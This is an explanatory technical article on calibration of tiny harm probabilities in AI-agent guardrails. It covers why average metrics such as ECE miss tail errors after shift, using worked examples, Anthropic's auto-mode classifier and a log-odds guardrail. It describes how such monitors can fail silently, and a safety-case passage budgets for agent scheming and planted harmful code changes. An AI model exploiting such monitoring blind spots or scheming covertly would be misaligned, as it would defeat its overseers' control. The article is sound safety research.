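# Why Tail Probabilities Lose Calibration Under Shift Faster Than Average Calibration

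## What a calibrated probability of harm is, and what changes after evaluation

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and call other services. A harm estimator is a model that estimates the probability that each action the agent proposes will cause a specified harm, such as the loss of customer data. Software around the agent lets the action run when that probability is low enough, and otherwise blocks it or passes it to a person.

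*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails that reject an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed using "Scientist AI", a predictive model meant to have no goals of its own, as such a guardrail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. The argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are the mistakes that matter for calibration.

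Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already uses a simpler system similar to the harm estimator. In its "auto mode", a classifier checks shell commands, web requests and similar actions before they run, and gives a verdict without a probability. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast yes-or-no filter, followed by a slower check with written reasoning for whatever the filter flags. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

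A harm estimator can be well calibrated on average, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequency of harm over the evaluation data as a whole, and still be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred where it gives one in a million. A change between evaluation and deployment also tends to make these small probabilities inaccurate before it visibly affects average calibration. This is partly because common inputs or large probabilities dominate average scores, so errors among tiny probabilities barely affect them. Developers also fit a function called a recalibration map on labelled cases to turn a model's raw scores into calibrated probabilities, for example by Platt scaling or temperature scaling. The map is less reliable for tiny probabilities because its shape comes from the scores where labelled cases are plentiful. Finally, the same absolute increase in risk is proportionally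 much larger for a small probability. One extra harm per ten thousand actions raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.2001, but raises one in a million to 101 in a million.

### A running example

Suppose an agent system takes 10 million actions a day. The estimator gives 9,990,000 of them a one-in-a-million probability of harm, and these run without review. The other 10,000 get a probability of 0.2 and go to human reviewers. Before launch, the developers recalibrated the estimator on 10,000 labelled actions. Half of these were harmful, and all 10,000 had raw scores between 0.01 and 0.99.

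If the forecasts are right, about ten harmful actions a day run without review and about 2,000 go to the reviewers. If the true probability for the routine actions is one in ten thousand, about 1,000 harmful actions a day run without review. The developers cannot tell from their labelled set whether the forecasts are right, because it contains no action with a raw score below 0.01. The observed score range, which is the interval of raw scores with enough cases of both outcomes to determine the map, therefore extends no lower than 0.01.

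The invented developers have 5,000 labelled harmful actions, more than real developers could easily collect. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees but on only 52 real dangerous actions, because an agent had to attempt each one in a real session and somebody had to catch and label it. A real set of 5,000 would consist largely of staged or synthetic actions. Anthropic also generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data, and the full classifier missed 5.7% of those, compared with 17% of the 52 real actions. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how far synthetic data understate the miss rate, but it is a reason to be careful about which harms a labelled set contains.

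### Calibration and its average error

A forecast is calibrated if the event happens in a fraction Q of the cases given probability Q. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, write this condition for a yes-or-no event as P(Y = 1 | forecast = Q) = Q, for every value Q that the forecast takes. Here Y is 1 when the action causes the harm.

Calibration does not measure how well the estimator separates dangerous actions from safe ones. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a model can get a perfect calibration score by giving every case the base rate. Here, the base rate is the fraction of all cases in which the harm occurs. In the running example, if the forecasts are correct, it is 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.2, or about two in ten thousand. An estimator that returned this figure for every action would be perfectly calibrated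 but useless as a guardrail.

The most common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

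Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, ȳ_b is the fraction of cases in the bin that are harmful, and c̄_b is the mean forecast in the bin. According to *Beyond ECE* (2026), evaluators usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into 15 bins of equal width. The lowest bin then runs from 0 to about 0.067, so forecasts of one in a million and one in a hundred fall in the same bin.

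The running example has only two forecast values, so it needs no bins. A University of Washington course note, *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, gives the applicable version of the ECE, which weights the gap at each forecast value by how often that value occurs. If the routine actions turn out harmful a hundred times as often as forecast, they add 0.999 × 0.000099 to the ECE, or about 0.0001. If the reviewed actions turn out harmful 30% of the time instead of 20%, they add 0.001 × 0.1, which is also about 0.0001. Each error amounts to roughly 1,000 unexpected harmful actions a day. A reviewer sees only those in the second case, but the ECE is about the same in both.

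### Differences, ratios and log-odds

ECE measures the difference between forecast and observed frequency, but for small probabilities the ratio is usually more informative. Relative error here means the larger of the true probability and the forecast, divided by the smaller. Matsubara and colleagues compare a forecast of 0.49 where the frequency is 0.50 with a forecast of 0.0001 where the frequency is 0.01. The second forecast is slightly better by difference, although it is off by a factor of 100. Lane lists the same defect among seven shortcomings of ECE, using forecasts of 0.001 against a frequency of 0.01.

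Such comparisons are easier to make in log-odds, also called the logit. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of one half has log-odds of 0, one in a hundred has −4.6, and one in a million has −13.8. For small probabilities, a change of 2.3 in log-odds multiplies or divides the probability by about ten.

| Forecast | True probability | Difference | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
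|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 | 100 | 4.6 |

In the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe, the system withholds its answer when the log-odds of harm from answering exceed those of harm from abstaining by more than a set threshold.

Whether small probabilities lose calibration faster than large ones depends on the unit used to measure the change. If a shift multiplies all odds of harm by ten, every probability moves by the same 2.3 in log-odds, whether it is small or large. Measured as a ratio, small probabilities change more, since one in a million becomes ten in a million while 0.2 becomes 0.71. Measured as a difference, they change far less.

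### Two meanings of "tail"

People who work on rare events use "tail" in two senses, and calibration fails for a different reason in each. The first sense is rare inputs, the kinds of action that few forecasts cover. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) grouped a sample of 998,481 tool calls into clusters, and in one of the riskier clusters agents relocated metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories. An estimator might give such an action a probability of harm of 0.2 or 0.9, but an evaluation set contains hardly any of these actions, so nobody can measure how often they cause harm or fit a calibration map for them. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes work that uses the term similarly for categories, where "head" classes hold most of the data and "tail" classes hold little.

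"Tail" can also mean very small probabilities, which a system may assign to nearly every input. In the running example, the 9,990,000 routine actions are very common, but harms among them are rare. At a rate of one in a million, labelling 10,000 more routine actions would add only 0.01 harms to the data on average.

ECE can hide miscalibration both on rare inputs and in tiny probabilities, because each term in the formula is a share of cases multiplied by the gap between forecast and observed frequency. Rare inputs add little to the total because their share is close to zero, however large the gap. Tiny probabilities may cover nearly all cases, but the gap is small because the forecast and the observed frequency are both small. Developers can often collect or stage more laboratory actions, but they learn almost nothing about a rate of one in a million from more routine traffic until the volume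 is enormous. Here, "tail probability" always means a forecast of one in ten thousand or less, at a level where the evaluation data contain few or no harms.

The worst case is an action that is both unusual and dangerous. It may receive the same one-in-a-million probability of harm as routine actions because its raw score doesn't distinguish it from them.

### One action and a population of actions

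Calibration describes groups of cases that share a forecast, so nobody can check a probability of one in a million against a single action. The action either causes harm or does not, and as Lane notes, only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 can be free of error for a single case. Cases that share a forecast may also have very different probabilities of harm. Suppose that 20 of the 9,990,000 routine actions have an even chance of causing harm and the others have practically none. Ten harms follow on average, so the forecast of one in a million is calibrated, though it is far too low for each of the 20.

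A rate over a population gives even less information. Moreo proves that the mean of perfectly calibrated forecasts equals the rate of the event in the population. By the definition of calibration, each forecast value times the number of cases that received it equals the number of events among those cases. Summing these products over all forecast values gives the total number of events.

The converse does not hold. Suppose the true probability of harm is one in ten thousand for the routine actions and 0.1 for the reviewed ones. About 1,999 of the day's actions are then harmful, compared with the roughly 2,010 that the forecasts implied. The predicted rate is within one per cent of the true rate, even though the tail probability is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

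This limits what much of the evidence can establish, because studies of rare misbehaviour mostly report rates. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is useful for describing the traffic but doesn't give a probability for any one call, and Anthropic cautions that its averages can obscure the riskiest deployments. Forecasting such a rate correctly is mild evidence that the individual forecasts behind it are calibrated, while missing it is stronger evidence that they aren't, because forecasts can't all be calibrated if their mean differs from the true rate.

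### Three kinds of shift

An estimator is calibrated with respect to a particular distribution of cases, and Moreo writes that a classifier is unlikely to stay well calibrated across different distributions. A shift is any difference between the distributions of cases in evaluation and deployment. Here x is an action together with all the context available to the estimator, and y is whether harm follows. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes the standard types of shift by which part of the joint distribution of x and y changes.

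Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of harm given the input stays the same. For example, if a company evaluates its agent on engineers' work and then opens it to the finance department, payment instructions become common. Such changes can happen quickly. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and suspects that people's projects also changed as they returned from holiday.

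An estimator that returned the exact probability of harm for every x would stay calibrated when the mix of inputs changed. Real estimators give the same score to inputs with different risks, so a new mix changes the average risk among inputs with that score. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, built a synthetic case in which a recalibrated classifier gave some points a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. In the original data, 70 to 80% of those points were positive, as calibration requires. In the shifted data, nearly all were, although the true probability at each point had not changed. The same can happen in the running example. If the number of dangerous actions among the routine ones rises from 20 to 2,000, they are still only one in 5,000, but the harms rise from ten a day to 1,000.

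Label shift means that the base rate of harm changes, but harmful cases look the same as before, and so do harmless ones. For example, attackers might plant ten times as many copies of a known malicious instruction in web pages, so that the agent proposes ten times as many of the same harmful actions. Developers also cause label shift when they assemble data. The labelled set in the running example is half harmful, compared with two in ten thousand in deployment. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) observes that reweighting data by class always produces a pure label shift, because it doesn't change the distribution within each class. Correcting for the shift means multiplying the odds by a constant, here about 1/5,000, which subtracts about 8.5 from every log-odds.

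That correction needs harmful examples that resemble the harms that occur in deployment. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the correction works after undersampling, which discards cases from the larger class, but fails after SMOTE, which adds synthetic cases to the smaller class and so distorts what that class looks like. Staged harmful actions could distort the harmful class in the same way.

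Conditional shift, often called concept shift, is a change in the probability of harm given the same input. For example, if an administrator connects a test database to live customer accounts, a delete command that was harmless last week now destroys real records. Whether two inputs count as the same depends on what information the estimator receives. If the input x included the state of the database, the change in this example would be a covariate shift, with more actions now aimed at live systems. The classifier in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but, by design, none of the tool outputs, so its x excludes any fact that appears only in those outputs.

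Some changes fit none of these descriptions. When an agent gains a tool that did not exist during evaluation, actions with that tool have no earlier probability of harm, so nobody can say whether it has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that where deployment contains inputs the evaluation distribution did not cover, the usual definition of conditional shift does not apply, and the shift cannot be estimated from any amount of data.

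## How accurate a tail probability must be for the decision that uses it

An error in a tail probability matters only if it changes a decision. A forecast of one in a million can be wrong by a factor of ten and still lead to the right choice, while in another setting an error of a factor of four is enough to reverse the choice. Anyone relying on such a forecast therefore needs to first work out how large an error would change the decision.

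### Thresholds and margins

The simplest rule is to run an action if the probability of harm p times the loss L from that harm is less than the benefit B of running it, which means p must be below B/L. *Operational Calibration* (2019) uses a close variant, in which a correct prediction gains 1, a wrong one loses u, and the break-even confidence is u/(1+u). The break-even probability of being wrong is then 1/(1+u), which is approximately 1/u when u is large.

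Suppose the estimator gives an action a one-in-a-million probability of harm, but the true probability is one in 100,000. If the action is worth $1 and the harm would cost $1,000, the action is worth running as long as the probability of harm is below one in a thousand. Both probabilities are below that threshold, so running the action is right either way. If the action is worth $3 and the harm would cost $1 million, the threshold falls to three in a million, which is above the estimate but below the true probability. The developers run the action because they estimate an expected loss of $1, but the true expected loss is $10, so they lose $7 on average each time.

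Dividing the threshold by the forecast gives the largest factor by which the forecast can be too low without making the decision wrong. That factor is 1,000 in the first case and three in the second.

Ideally, decision-makers would compare the threshold with the true frequency of harm among actions that receive a given forecast. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) points out that they don't know this frequency, so they use the forecast instead. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure the loss that results. In their example, it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. Someone who takes an umbrella at 50% or more would make the same choices with corrected forecasts, so they lose nothing despite an ECE of 0.2.

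Hu and Wu also define the calibration decision loss, which is the most that calibrating the forecasts could improve the average payoff in any decision whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It is never more than twice the ECE. The loss grows in proportion to the stakes, so it can be large even when the probabilities are tiny. In the running example, a hundredfold underestimate for the routine actions gives an ECE of about 0.0001 and a decision loss of at most 0.0002. If the payoffs span $1 million, the loss is up to $200 per action, while each action might be worth $3.

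*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes that when a decision uses a single threshold, a model can support the best decisions as long as the true frequency at each score is on the same side of the threshold as the score, even if the model is otherwise badly calibrated. If the base rate is uncertain, the model has to be calibrated over a band of probabilities instead. An agent's harm estimator also has to be calibrated over a band, because deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database have very different thresholds.

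The threshold also depends on what would happen if the action did not run immediately. *CASEL* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, intervenes when the expected reduction in harm exceeds the cost of intervening. If a $3 review would catch every harm and each harm costs $1 million, review is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds three in a million. If reviewers catch only half the harms, the threshold doubles to six in a million.

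The requirement is stricter when an alternative to acting preserves most of the gain. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) considers a voice assistant that is 95% sure that someone is addressing it, 95% sure who is speaking and 95% sure what they said. The probability that all three are right is about 0.86. If asking a clarifying question always worked but reduced the gain from acting correctly by 30%, the assistant should act without asking only if the loss from a mistake is at most about 1.1 times the full gain. If the only alternative were to do nothing, the break-even formula above would allow a loss of up to about six times the gain.

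Some decision rules also cap the probability of a large loss, regardless of the action's benefit. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an agent acts only if the expected loss is below a fixed limit and no greater than the loss from abstaining, and the probability of a large loss is below a cap. The margin is then the cap divided by the forecast probability.

Developers who can bound the error in a forecast can move the threshold to allow for it. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) derives the threshold that minimises worst-case regret when the largest difference between the forecast and the true probability is known. A bound on this difference is rarely useful in the tail. If the error can be as large as 0.001, the true probability behind a forecast of one in a million could be anything from zero to about one in a thousand. A bound on the ratio of the true probability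 to the forecast is more useful. If the true probability is at most ten times the forecast, a developer who runs only actions with forecasts below three in ten million keeps the true probability below three in a million. In the running example, however, this stricter threshold would send all 9,990,000 routine actions to review.

### From one action to a fleet

Developers run many copies of an agent at once, so a small error in the estimated probability of harm per action can add up to many incidents. In the running example, if the true probability is one in 100,000, there are about 100 unreviewed harms a day instead of ten, or roughly 36,500 a year instead of 3,650.

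At $1,000 per harm, the error raises the daily loss from about $10,000 to $100,000. This hardly matters if each action is worth $1, because the routine actions bring in about $10 million a day. At $1 million per harm and $3 per action, the daily loss rises from about $10 million to $100 million. The actions bring in about $30 million a day, so the error turns a net gain into a net loss. These are the same two decisions as before, with the dollar amounts multiplied by the number of actions.

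*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phone apps, lets an action run if the action's risk score is at or below a calibrated threshold. The threshold is meant to limit a quantity of this kind, the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and allowed to run. In the running example, that share is about one in a million if the forecast is right.

A company may also limit the number of harms directly. If it can tolerate 20 a day, the average probability for the routine actions must stay below about two in a million, which is twice the forecast of one in a million. Doubling the traffic would use up that margin even if the forecast were correct. If the harm is serious enough that the company can tolerate only one a year, the average must be below about three in ten billion. A forecast of one in a million would then rule out unreviewed operation even if it were accurate.

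### A guardrail that compares log-odds

In the log-odds guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm twice, once assuming the system releases an answer and once assuming the system withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α.

If the predictor underestimates the probability of harm after release by a factor of ten, the calculated rise is about 2.3 too low, however small the probability is. The table shows two cases in which release is predicted to double the probability of harm but actually multiplies it by 20.

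| Probability if withheld | Forecast if released | True probability if released | Predicted rise in log-odds | True rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 20 in a million | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 3.01 |

With α set to 1, the system wrongly releases the answer in both cases, but the release adds a thousand times more risk in the second. Under a rule based on expected loss, the first error might be negligible. The choice of rule therefore affects how accurate tail probabilities must be, just as the choice of unit affects whether small probabilities seem to lose calibration faster.

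Comparing the two estimates helps when both are wrong in the same way. If the predictor has the base rate wrong and both odds are ten times too low, the errors cancel and the factor by which the odds rise is still correct. An error about the effect of the answer doesn't cancel, for example if the predictor misses a way someone could misuse the answer.

Bengio and colleagues say developers should choose α conservatively to allow for estimation error. If the predictor may be wrong by a factor of ten, developers need an α of about 0.7 to keep the true rise below 3. No positive α is low enough to keep it below 2.

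A log-odds rule can also permit large increases in risk while blocking tiny ones. With α at 1, the system would release an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.2 to 0.3, a rise of 0.54 in log-odds. It would withhold one that raised the probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million. The rule may also miss changes between very small probabilities, because Bengio and colleagues clip probabilities at a fixed minimum ε to avoid infinite log-odds. If ε were one in ten thousand, the system would replace both one in a million and one in 100,000 with ε and calculate no rise between them.

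The threshold α applies to each release separately. Bengio and colleagues set another limit for the whole deployment, because many acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable total. If 100 releases each raised the odds of the same harm by 5%, the odds would end up about 130 times as high. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could divide the deployment limit among the releases, but only after establishing how the individual changes combine.

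### Probability budgets in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products made with the agent.

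Barrett and colleagues allocate half of this budget, 1 in 20,000, to harms that involve human malice. They split the other half equally between mistakes and scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each. Scheming means that the agent covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's intentions. Every harm scenario belongs to exactly one branch, so the probabilities can be added.

The three allocations add up to exactly 1 in 10,000, so if every branch were estimated to be at its limit, any underestimate in one would break the main claim unless another branch was overestimated. If the true probability of harm from scheming were ten times its allocation, the total would be 13 in 40,000, or about 1 in 3,100. Even if the other branches contributed no risk, scheming alone would reach 1 in 10,000 if its true probability were four times its allocation. With the other branches at their limits, the estimate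 for scheming would have to be no higher than 1 in 400,000 for the main claim to hold if that estimate were ten times too low.

The draft also divides scheming into harm through the product code and harm from the agent acting on RobotCorp's own systems. Barrett and colleagues have not yet decided how to split the scheming budget between the two, but they give the product code a limit of 1 in 40,000, which is the entire budget. Taken literally, this leaves nothing for harm from the agent acting on RobotCorp's systems.

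Budgets like these require extremely small probabilities for individual actions. Suppose the agent made 100,000 code changes in the three months, and each had a one-in-a-million probability of causing unacceptable harm through scheming. The expected number of such harms would be 0.1, which is 4,000 times the allocation. Staying within the allocation would require an average probability of about one in four billion per change. Some of that reduction could come from other safeguards, such as giving the robots physical limits that the agent's code can't override.

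RobotCorp also needs a target for the share of planted harmful changes that its code checks catch. Here too, the error that matters is a ratio, in this case of the actual miss rate to the believed one. If the checks catch 99% when the developers believe they catch 99.9%, ten times as many harmful changes get through as they expect.

Barrett and colleagues list the lack of any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target as an open problem, and they have not assessed how confident anyone should be in the claim. They also changed the case so that it supports RobotCorp's decision about whether to fund more safety work, leaving the deployment decision for later. Because the company can reverse a decision to stop the work, this choice can rest on much rougher estimates than deployment would need.

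### Why underestimates and overestimates cost different amounts

The action worth $3 could cause $1 million in harm. If the forecast probability of harm is one in a million and the true probability is one in 100,000, the developers run an action they should have blocked and lose $7 on average. If the two probabilities are swapped, they block an action with an expected loss of only $1 and give up $2 on average. Over all the routine actions, the underestimate costs about $70 million a day and the overestimate about $20 million.

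The gap between the cost of an underestimate and the cost of an overestimate widens as the errors grow. An overestimate, however large, costs at most the $3 that the blocked action was worth. An underestimate costs $97 per action if the true probability is one in ten thousand, and more if it is higher. Developers can build this asymmetry into the loss function they use to score an estimator.

Underestimates are also harder to discover. An action whose risk is overestimated goes to a reviewer, who can see that it is harmless and record the error. An action whose risk is underestimated runs without review, so the developers learn of the mistake only if somebody notices the damage and traces it back to the action.

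Still, a guardrail that overestimates everything would be of little use. Under Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, refusing a reasonable request because of "possible but highly unlikely harms" is a failure, and so is taking an action that could cause severe or irreversible harm. Overestimates can also make the system less safe by overloading reviewers. If the estimator in the running example wrongly flagged 0.1% of the routine actions, it would send 9,990 more actions to review each day and double the workload. Barrett and colleagues therefore require RobotCorp's checks to meet their target at a sustainable false-positive rate, and plan a trial to see whether reviewers catch fewer faults as they work through more changes.

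Blocking an action can itself be dangerous. If an agent proposes to install an urgent security patch and is blocked because the risk was overestimated, the system stays open to attack. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that the threshold needs separate analysis where it isn't. The developers would have to compare the probabilities of harm from installing the patch and from waiting, and both may be tail probabilities.

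## What an average calibration score can detect at very low rates

Developers who know how large an error they can tolerate also need to know whether their evaluation would detect an error of that size. They most likely measure calibration with the ECE.

### How much a group of actions can add to ECE

If the actions with forecast f make up a share w of all actions, and a fraction r of them turn out to be harmful, they add this amount to ECE:

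$$w\,|r-f|$$

When the forecast f is below the harm rate r, the gap r − f is at most r. The group therefore adds at most w × r to ECE, which is the share of all actions that are harmful and belong to the group. If the routine actions in the running example cause harm at a rate of one in ten thousand, they add at most 0.0001 to ECE, however low the forecast. A forecast of one in a million would be wrong by a factor of 100 and a forecast of one in a trillion by a factor of 100 million, but the second would add only about 1% more to ECE than the first.

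An estimator can have a low ECE without identifying any harmful actions. If it returns zero for every action, all the actions fall in one group, and the gap between the predicted and actual rates of harm is the base rate. ECE therefore equals the base rate, which is about 0.0002 in the running example. This estimator would let all of the roughly 2,000 harmful actions a day run, and its ECE would be even lower if harm were rarer.

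The same is true of smaller errors. Suppose the true probability of harm for the routine actions is one in 100,000, ten times the forecast. The gap is 0.000009 and the routine actions are 99.9% of the total, so they add about 0.000009 to ECE. Now suppose the routine forecasts are right, but 25% of the reviewed actions are harmful against a forecast of 20%. The gap of 0.05 applies to one action in a thousand and adds 0.00005. Underestimating the risk of the reviewed actions by a factor of 1.25 therefore adds more than five times as much to ECE as underestimating the risk of the routine ones by a factor of ten.

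Sampling noise can hide the tail error altogether. If the developers label 1,000 reviewed actions to check the forecast of 0.2, the frequency they observe has a standard error of about 0.013. This noise alone typically moves ECE by about 0.00001, as much as the tenfold error adds.

### Are these contributions too small?

A defender of ECE can argue that these numbers should be this small. Each group's contribution to ECE is the number of harms its forecasts miscount, per action taken. At 10 million actions a day, 0.000009 is 90 unforecast harms and 0.00005 is 500. Anyone who wants the forecasts to predict the number of harms should worry more about the reviewed actions, and ECE also counts their error as the larger one. On this view, the factor of ten sounds alarming only because the starting probability is tiny, and tail probabilities lose calibration faster only if the loss is measured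 as a ratio.

The arithmetic behind this objection is correct, but not every miscounted harmful action causes harm. In the running example, the 500 extra harmful actions go to reviewers, while the 90 in the tail run without review. If the reviewers catch everything, the error among the reviewed actions causes no damage. They would have to miss more than 18% of the 500 for that error to cause more harms than the tail error.

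The harms may also differ in severity. If an unreviewed harm is more than about six times as severe as a reviewed one, perhaps because nobody notices it for weeks, the tail error does more damage even when both kinds of harm occur. Reviewed harms could instead be the more severe ones, since an estimator may already give its highest probabilities to the most destructive actions.

Some limits also hold only if the ratio of error stays below a certain value. A tenfold tail error would break the company's limit of 20 unreviewed harms a day, no matter how accurate the forecasts for reviewed actions were. The log-odds guardrail of Bengio and colleagues also depends on ratios.

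If none of these conditions holds, the objection is correct. Suppose every action runs without review, every harm is equally bad, and the developers care only about the total number of harms. Then an error that adds 500 harms is worse than one that adds 90, and ECE weights the two errors correctly. Where the conditions do hold, developers can do better by computing the error separately for the actions that run unreviewed and comparing it with the forecast.

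### Bins, the Brier score and log loss

So far each forecast value has had its own group. Real estimators produce a continuous range of forecasts, so evaluators have to group them into bins, and errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose the estimator gives 90,000 of the routine actions a forecast of one in 1,000, and all of them are harmless. It gives the other 9,900,000 a forecast of one in a million, but their true probability of harm is one in 100,000. Both groups fall in the lowest of the usual 15 bins. The forecasts imply about 100 harms a day in that bin, and about 99 occur, so ECE is almost zero even though every forecast in the bin is wrong by a factor of at least ten.

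Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, warn that estimates of ECE are highly sensitive to how the evaluator draws the bins. In their experiments, they used only three equal intervals for each class so that every bin had enough samples. With bins that wide, the routine and reviewed actions in the running example would share a bin. If the true probabilities were one in ten thousand for the routine actions and 0.1 for the reviewed ones, the two groups' errors would mostly cancel, and ECE would be about 0.000001, compared with 0.0002 if the evaluator kept the groups apart. Bins that each cover a factor of ten, such as one in a million to one in 100,000, would prevent most of this cancellation, but they wouldn't increase the maximum amount a tail group can add to ECE.

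Evaluators also use proper scoring rules, which are scores whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. Log loss is the average of −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. For a group with true frequency r and forecast f, an inaccurate forecast raises the expected Brier score by w(r − f)². It raises the expected log loss by

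$$w\left[r\ln\frac{r}{f}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-f}\right]$$

The table gives the increase in each score for the two errors in the running example.

| Score | Routine actions: true probability 0.00001, forecast 0.000001 | Reviewed actions: true probability 0.25, forecast 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.000009 | 0.00005 |
| Brier score | 0.00000000008 | 0.0000025 |
| Log loss | 0.000014 | 0.0000074 |

The Brier score is far worse than ECE at revealing the tail error, because squaring a tiny gap makes it much smaller. The error among the reviewed actions adds about 30,000 times as much to the score as the tail error does. The zero forecast also gets a good Brier score, since that score, like its ECE, equals the base rate.

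Log loss reverses the order, and the tail error adds nearly twice as much to the score as the error among the reviewed actions. Log loss is also infinite when an estimator forecasts zero probability of harm for an action that then causes harm. The claim that tail errors barely affect average scores is therefore wrong for expected log loss.

In practice, log loss depends on whether the evaluation happens to contain a harm. Among 10,000 labelled routine actions, each with a true probability of harm of one in 100,000 and a forecast of one in a million, there is a 90% chance that none is harmful. If none is, the average log loss is about one in a million, the same as it would be if the forecasts were right, so the developers see no sign of a problem. If one action is harmful, that one case adds 13.8 to the total and raises the average to about 0.0014.

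Moskvichev and Sejdinovic add that proper scores are of limited use for measuring calibration, because a model can also get a low loss by separating the classes well. They cite Merkle and Steyvers, who found that different scoring rules can rank the same models differently, as the Brier score and log loss do in the table.

### When the inputs change but the model's errors do not

ECE also depends on how often each kind of input occurs, so it can change under covariate shift even if the model's error on each input stays the same. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic show this with a model that has only two possible inputs. The true probability is 0.5 for both, but the model gives 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so its errors are 0.2 and 0.1. ECE is 0.2 if every case has the first input, 0.1 if every case has the second, and somewhere in between for a mixture. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic sum the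 gaps over both outcomes, which doubles these figures, and their printed formula swaps the shares of the two inputs, but neither point affects the conclusion. In their example of a hiring model, ECE would depend on how many men and how many women the company chose to interview.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic then repeated the exercise with simulated data. The inputs x ranged from −1 to 1, the true probability was 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the model used 1/(1 + e^(−5x)), which is overconfident everywhere except at zero. At x = 0.5, for example, the model gives 0.92 where the true probability is 0.62. They moved the centre of the inputs from one end of the range to the other, drawing 1,000 samples at each position. The estimated ECE varied clearly, although the model and the true probability at each x stayed the same.

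A shift can therefore lower ECE while the tail gets worse. Suppose the running example has both errors, so ECE is about 0.000059. After launch, the share of actions that go to review falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the true probability for routine actions doubles to 2 in 100,000. The tail forecast is now wrong by a factor of 20 instead of 10, but ECE has fallen to about 0.000024. A developer who monitored only ECE would conclude that calibration had improved.

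Moskvichev and Sejdinovic propose a score that compares the true and forecast distributions at each forecast value without weighting by how often that value occurs. The score equals 0.1 in the two-input example whatever the mixture, and it stayed almost constant in the simulation. It is still poorly suited to tail probabilities because it measures differences rather than ratios. Its simplest form, used in the two-input example, adds up the squared differences, so the error of 0.05 among the reviewed actions would count about 30 million times as much as the tenfold tail error.

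### Unusual inputs in image classifiers

An average can also hide poor calibration on unusual inputs when the probabilities are large. In *Beyond Confidence* (NeurIPS 2023), Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues measured this in image and text classifiers. They used normal distributions fitted to the training data to estimate how likely each image's features were under the best-fitting class, and called an image atypical if that likelihood was low. They then sorted the test images into five equal groups by atypicality and computed ECE in each group with ten bins.

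For ResNet50, an image classifier tested on the ImageNet collection of photographs, ECE rose from 0.021 in the most typical fifth of images to 0.078 in the most atypical fifth. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant, reduced these figures to 0.018 and 0.049, but the atypical images were still much worse calibrated than the typical ones. Before scaling, ECE for the larger ResNet152 rose similarly, from 0.029 to 0.084.

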